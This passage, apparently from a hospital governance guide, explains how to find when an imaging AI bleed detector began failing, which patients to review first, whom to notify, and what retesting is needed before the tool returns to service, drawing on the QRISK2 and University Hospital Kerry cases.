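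Suppose the last evidence that the tool was working is an audit from 32 weeks ago. Staff can start with a week in the middle and compare the tool's flags with that week's diagnoses. The hospital sees about 56 bleeds a week, so a working tool would flag all 56 and the faulty one about 42. If the fault is already present that week, staff check an earlier week, and if not, a later one. Five checks narrow 32 weeks to one. This works for a sudden fault, but drift has no clear starting date, so the hospital has to choose one, such as the week when accuracy fell below its agreed minimum.

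If the fault lies in the model file or a setting, staff can find when it started faster by running old scans through a clean copy of the model and looking for the first day on which the copy's scores differ from those in the log.

Either method relies on the hospital's log for each scan. PACS-AI, an open platform for running imaging AI in hospitals, also records clinicians' interactions with every result, according to *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026). These records may show whether anyone relied on a given result.

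When a tool has been giving wrong answers for years, details of how it was used can narrow down which results need checking. An older British case involved QRISK2, a conventional predictive algorithm that GPs use to estimate a patient's risk of heart disease. It failed unnoticed, much as an AI tool could. In 2016, investigators found that a widely used patient-record system had been translating some medical codes wrongly, so QRISK2 could give scores that were too high or too low. According to the GP magazine Pulse, scores since 2009 may have been wrong if the calculator filled itself in from the patient's record, but not if the doctor had cleared the form and typed in the details, or had used the online version.

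### Which patients should the hospital review first?

A look-back review re-examines patients whose care may have been affected by faulty AI outputs. The hospital should decide whom to review first based on how badly an error could hurt each patient and how much time remains to treat them.

In the 18-day example, the hospital did 2,880 scans, of which 144 showed a bleed. The tool flagged 108 of these and missed 36. Suppose radiologists found 34 of the 36 anyway, some of them late, and missed two. The hospital doesn't yet know about those two patients, whose scans are among the 2,738 that the tool didn't flag and radiologists reported as clear.

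| Order | Patients | What to do | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Those with a possible bleed that nobody reported | Re-read the scan, then phone or recall the patient | The same day |
| 2 | The 34 whose bleed the radiologist found without a flag | Check how long each waited and whether the delay calls for more treatment | Within days |
| 3 | Patients who have died | Find out whether the error contributed, and tell the family | Within weeks |
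| 4 | The 108 whose bleed the tool flagged | Nothing, unless the fault also affected their results | Not needed |

The first group is hard to find. At ten minutes a scan, re-reading all 2,738 would take one radiologist 57 eight-hour days. The hospital could instead run them through a clean version of the tool, newest first, and have radiologists re-read only the scans it flags. The clean version may have its own weaknesses, so radiologists should also re-read a random sample of the rest. They should start with patients who are still in hospital or take blood thinners, whether or not the tool flags their scans.

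Reviewing the newest scans first makes sense for bleeds, because a patient scanned yesterday may still benefit from an operation, while one scanned a year ago has usually recovered, returned to hospital or died. With a slow-growing cancer, the patients scanned earliest may be closest to the point where treatment stops working. A review of missed lung nodules might therefore start with the most suspicious ones and, among similar nodules, take the oldest scans first. Patients who have since had a clear scan could come near the end.

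The QRISK2 review shows that most patients in a look-back may not need an appointment. Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* reports that up to 270,000 patients were affected, but the software company expected GPs to review most of them from their records. Only patients whose corrected score crossed a treatment threshold would need to be seen again. The UK device regulator, the MHRA, judged the overall risk low.

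Scans take much more work to review. University Hospital Kerry in Ireland reviewed every scan one radiologist had reported between March 2016 and July 2017, after three serious diagnostic errors came to light. No AI was involved. According to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, the hospital reviewed 46,234 scans of 26,754 patients and recalled 422 patients (1.6%) for repeat scans, 59 of whom needed further care. The Irish Times' *Scan reading errors at Kerry hospital linked to four premature deaths* reports serious errors in almost 1,300 scans and one patient who waited 76 weeks for a correct diagnosis of lung cancer.

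Newstalk's *Radiology review at University Hospital Kerry reveals 11 delayed diagnoses* (2018) reports that 11 patients had a delayed cancer diagnosis and that four of them had died by the time the findings came out in December 2018. RTÉ reports that the review itself found only three of the 11 cases. Others were discovered when patients returned to the hospital during the review.

A hospital should tell GPs and emergency departments about the problem within the first day or two, so that they can reconsider a "clear" scan if a patient comes back with symptoms. Kerry could identify the affected period more easily than most hospitals with faulty AI could, because it knew exactly when the radiologist had worked there.

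### Who has to be told?

The council wants hospitals to check whether an incident triggers a report to the FDA, a breach notice for patient data, or a state requirement. US hospitals have ten working days to report a death that a medical device may have caused or contributed to, both to the FDA and to the manufacturer. They normally report a serious injury only to the manufacturer. They don't need to prove first that the device was at fault. Hospitals should tell the supplier about the problem immediately in any case, because other hospitals may be running the same version.

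Deciding when to tell patients is harder. Writing to all 2,880 on the first day will frighten thousands of people to reach two, but if the hospital waits until the review is complete, those two may come to harm. A reasonable compromise is to phone patients as soon as a radiologist suspects a missed bleed, and write to the others once the hospital can tell them whether the error affected their care. If the news is likely to leak, the hospital should open a telephone line sooner.

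### When can the AI return to service?

The council's governance guide requires the hospital to identify and fix the root cause before putting the AI back into use. The hospital must also retest the model against its original benchmarks and on data representative of the incident period. Clinicians must assess whether any patients need follow-up, and the hospital should reconsider the system's risk rating.

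For the bleed detector, the hospital could turn the retest into four checks:

- The tool flags all 36 bleeds that it missed, and still flags the other 108.
- It flags at least 98 of 100 confirmed bleeds that the supplier has never had access to.
- It raises no more false flags than before on 1,000 scans without a bleed.
- It passes the daily test cases for a week in shadow mode, while radiologists work without it.

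The first check alone would be weak, because the supplier could adjust the model until it recognised those particular scans. The third is needed because a careless repair might lower the threshold and make the model flag far too many scans. Even if the model detected all 100 new bleeds, its true sensitivity could plausibly be as low as 96%.

Restoring the previous version is often quicker than repairing the current one. The council's third-party guide allows a shorter retest for a restored version, but the hospital still has to run it, because its scanners or patients may have changed since it last used that version. The guide also warns that recovery may take longer for AI than for other software. A week in shadow mode would use up the earlier fallback plan's entire one-week recovery time objective, so that plan needs enough staff for more than a week.

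Both the clinical safety lead and the head of security should approve the restart. They needn't wait for the entire look-back, which took Kerry more than a year, but the hospital should have dealt with the urgent cases before then. If nobody finds the cause, the tool can't meet the council's first condition. The hospital could then replace it, or vet a rebuilt version as it would a new product.

For the first two months, staff could set the flag-count alarm at two standard deviations instead of three and accept the extra false alarms. They should also add whichever check would have caught the original fault sooner.

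The council wants hospitals to rehearse each category of AI incident at least once every two years. A useful way to rehearse for silent failure is to choose a date six months ago and ask for a list of every patient whose scan the AI assessed on that date, with the model version and the result. If the hospital can't produce the list within a day, it should fix its logs.
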